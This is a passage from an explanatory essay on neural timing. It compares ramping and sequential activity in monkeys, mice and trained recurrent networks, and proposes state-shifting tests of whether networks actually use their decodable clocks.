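Cueva and colleagues found that monkeys rely heavily on ramps, which are steady rises or falls in firing rate. They fitted a straight line to each neuron's average firing rate and subtracted it from every trial. The accuracy of decoding time then fell close to chance, so most of the information about time had been in the ramps. They excluded the first half second after a stimulus, when activity changes rapidly. The same happened in RNNs they trained on the monkeys' tasks, but time remained easy to decode after the subtraction in a random network trained to repeat a complicated path.

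Ramps also make it easier to read a memory the same way at different times. With ramping activity, a classifier trained at one moment of a delay to predict whether a reward was coming was almost always right at other moments too. In the random network, whose activity kept moving into new dimensions, the same approach performed near chance. Sequences present the same difficulty, which helps explain why training with variable delays discourages them.

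In the task where monkeys compared two vibrations, the trained RNN reproduced the monkeys' neural activity only if it also had to predict when the second vibration would arrive. Without that requirement, the network held the first vibration at a fixed point, and elapsed time could not be read from its activity.

Not all trained networks rely mainly on ramps. Two years later, most units in Zhou and colleagues' networks fired in sequence, even though the required output was a ramp. The two 2020 studies do not directly contradict each other, since the monkey and mouse experiments also differed in brain area and task.

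### Memory and expected delays in the hippocampus

The same neural activity could both hold a memory and keep time, but most experiments cannot separate the two because the animal needs only one of them or the delay never changes. *Multiplexing working memory and time in the trajectories of neural networks* (Zhou, Seay et al., 2023) used tasks that required remembering a cue that also predicted the length of the delay. People learned the timing even when it was irrelevant. RNNs trained on the same tasks mostly developed a different neural sequence for each cue, so the activity encoded both the cue's identity and the time since it appeared, although this result depended on the task and training settings.

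*Hippocampal sequences represent working memory and implicit timing* (Dorian, Taxidis and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to mice. A mouse smelled one of two odours for one second, waited, and then smelled a second odour. It earned water by licking if the two differed. The delay was normally 2.5 seconds after one first odour and 5 seconds after the other. The mouse had to remember the first odour but did not need to know the delay. Once the mice had learned the task, the experimenters swapped the delays on 20% of trials.

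| Delay | Accuracy when expected | Accuracy when unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 5 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% |

Only the unexpected long delay reduced accuracy, though the mice responded slightly later after an unexpected delay of either length. The long delay lasted the same time whether or not the mice expected it, so forgetting over time cannot explain the drop. Dorian and colleagues suggest that the mice learned how long to keep each memory and let it expire afterwards.

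Recordings from 11 mice fit this idea. About 14% of active neurons in hippocampal area CA1 took part in sequences, one for each odour. On unexpectedly long trials, the short-delay sequence appeared to end before the second odour came. A memory held in a sequence would be lost at that point, just as elapsed time can no longer be read from a chain after its last group has fired.

The expected delay also affected the sequences. Of the short-delay neurons that peaked before the second odour, 11% peaked in the last half second, compared with 2% of the long-delay neurons that peaked in the same 3.5-second period. The population's activity changed faster as the second odour approached. The decoder estimated time more accurately during the short delay than during the same part of the long one, as expected if faster changes in activity are easier to distinguish from noise. In the second half of the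 long delay, the correlation between true and decoded time was only 0.14, though still above chance.

Running did not explain the faster change in activity, which remained in trials without running. But the experimenters did not silence CA1, so they could not tell whether the mice used these sequences. CA1 also has few excitatory connections between its own neurons, so the sequences may come from elsewhere.

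### Time that a decoder can read but the network may not use

The same problem appears in agents that Lin and colleagues trained to compare durations. The researchers fitted a decoder to correct trials, and it read the time since a stimulus began equally well on incorrect trials. If the agents had made mistakes because their clocks ran fast or slow, the decoder should have been less accurate on the incorrect trials. The decoder could also read time during the delay between the stimuli, when the agents did not need it.

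To answer correctly, the agents had to track elapsed time, remember the first duration and compare it with the second. If they failed at either of the last two steps, elapsed time could still be read from the network, so the result does not show that they ignored elapsed time. In rats estimating intervals, however, most errors came from neural sequences that ended too early, so how timing activity relates to errors may depend on the task.

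Silencing units cannot settle the question either, because it usually damages more than the clock. A better test is to shift the state along its path. If the network responds when its state reaches a certain point, pushing the state forwards by a distance $\Delta s$ should bring the response forward by

$$\Delta t_{\text{response}} = \frac{\Delta s}{v} .$$

If a bump normally moves at 1 radian per second, pushing it forwards by 0.5 radians should make the response half a second early. Holding the bump still for 0.6 seconds should delay the response by 0.6 seconds, and pushing the bump backwards during that time should delay the response further. The decoded time should shift by the same amount as the response. If the decoded time shifts but the response does not, the network is using something other than the bump's position to time its response.

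### Pausing and rewinding the clock in mice

*Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* (Yang, Inagaki and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to this test. Mice heard a cue and had to wait for an unmarked delay of 1 to 3 seconds before licking for a reward. The activity of many neurons in the frontal cortex and striatum ramped up before a lick, more slowly when the mouse licked later. A decoder could use this activity to estimate the time left until the lick.

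The experimenters used light to disturb each area for 0.6 seconds during the delay:

| Area disturbed | Average delay of the lick | Effect on the timing activity |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal cortex | 0.47 s | Returned to its earlier level, then continued |
| Striatum | 1.0 s | Slipped backwards, then continued from there |

Silencing the frontal cortex delayed licking as if it had paused an internal clock. Inhibiting striatal neurons of the direct pathway, which promotes movement, delayed licking by 0.4 seconds more than the inhibition lasted, as if the clock had also run backwards. The time decoded from neural activity shifted too, and stayed shifted after the inhibition ended. Neither manipulation changed lick times significantly when it came before the cue.

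The length of the delay depended on whether the disturbance moved activity along its usual path, not on the size of the disturbance. Silencing the cortex stopped nearly all its activity, while inhibiting the striatum changed average cortical firing very little. Yang and colleagues conclude that the striatum, perhaps with other areas beneath the cortex, adds up a signal from the cortex to produce the ramp. In a network model arranged this way, silencing the cortical part also caused a pause.

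The direction the clock moves is harder to predict from the change in firing. *Opponent regulation of action performance and timing by striatonigral and striatopallidal pathways* (2020) reports that exciting the direct pathway restarted a 10-second interval, so the mice responded most about 10 seconds after the stimulation began. So both exciting and inhibiting the same pathway can delay a response.

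### The missing test in trained networks

Studies of trained networks have disturbed the clock without measuring whether shifting its activity also shifts the time of the response. Lin and colleagues removed units, which impaired performance but did not move the clock to a known time. *Learning compositional sequences with multiple time scales through a hierarchical network* (2021) describes a trained spiking network in which one sequence acts as a slow clock. Cutting off the excitatory neurons' external input for 250 ms broke up the sequence instead of delaying it. This shows that the clock depends on this input, but not that the position of its activity sets the time of the response.

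The full test would be easy to run in Bi and Zhou's interval production task. An experimenter could let the network measure an interval for 600 ms, replace its state with one recorded at 800 ms, and immediately give the pulse that ends the interval. If the network uses its position on the path to measure time, it should later produce an interval of 800 ms. Replacing the state with another state recorded at 600 ms would check that the swap itself doesn't disrupt the network's timing.

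The same method works while the network produces an interval, as long as both states come from trials with the same target. Moving the state from a quarter of the way through the interval to halfway should make the response 300 ms early for a 1,200 ms interval and 150 ms early for a 600 ms one. If the activity tracked absolute time, moving the state ahead by the same number of milliseconds would make both responses early by the same amount.
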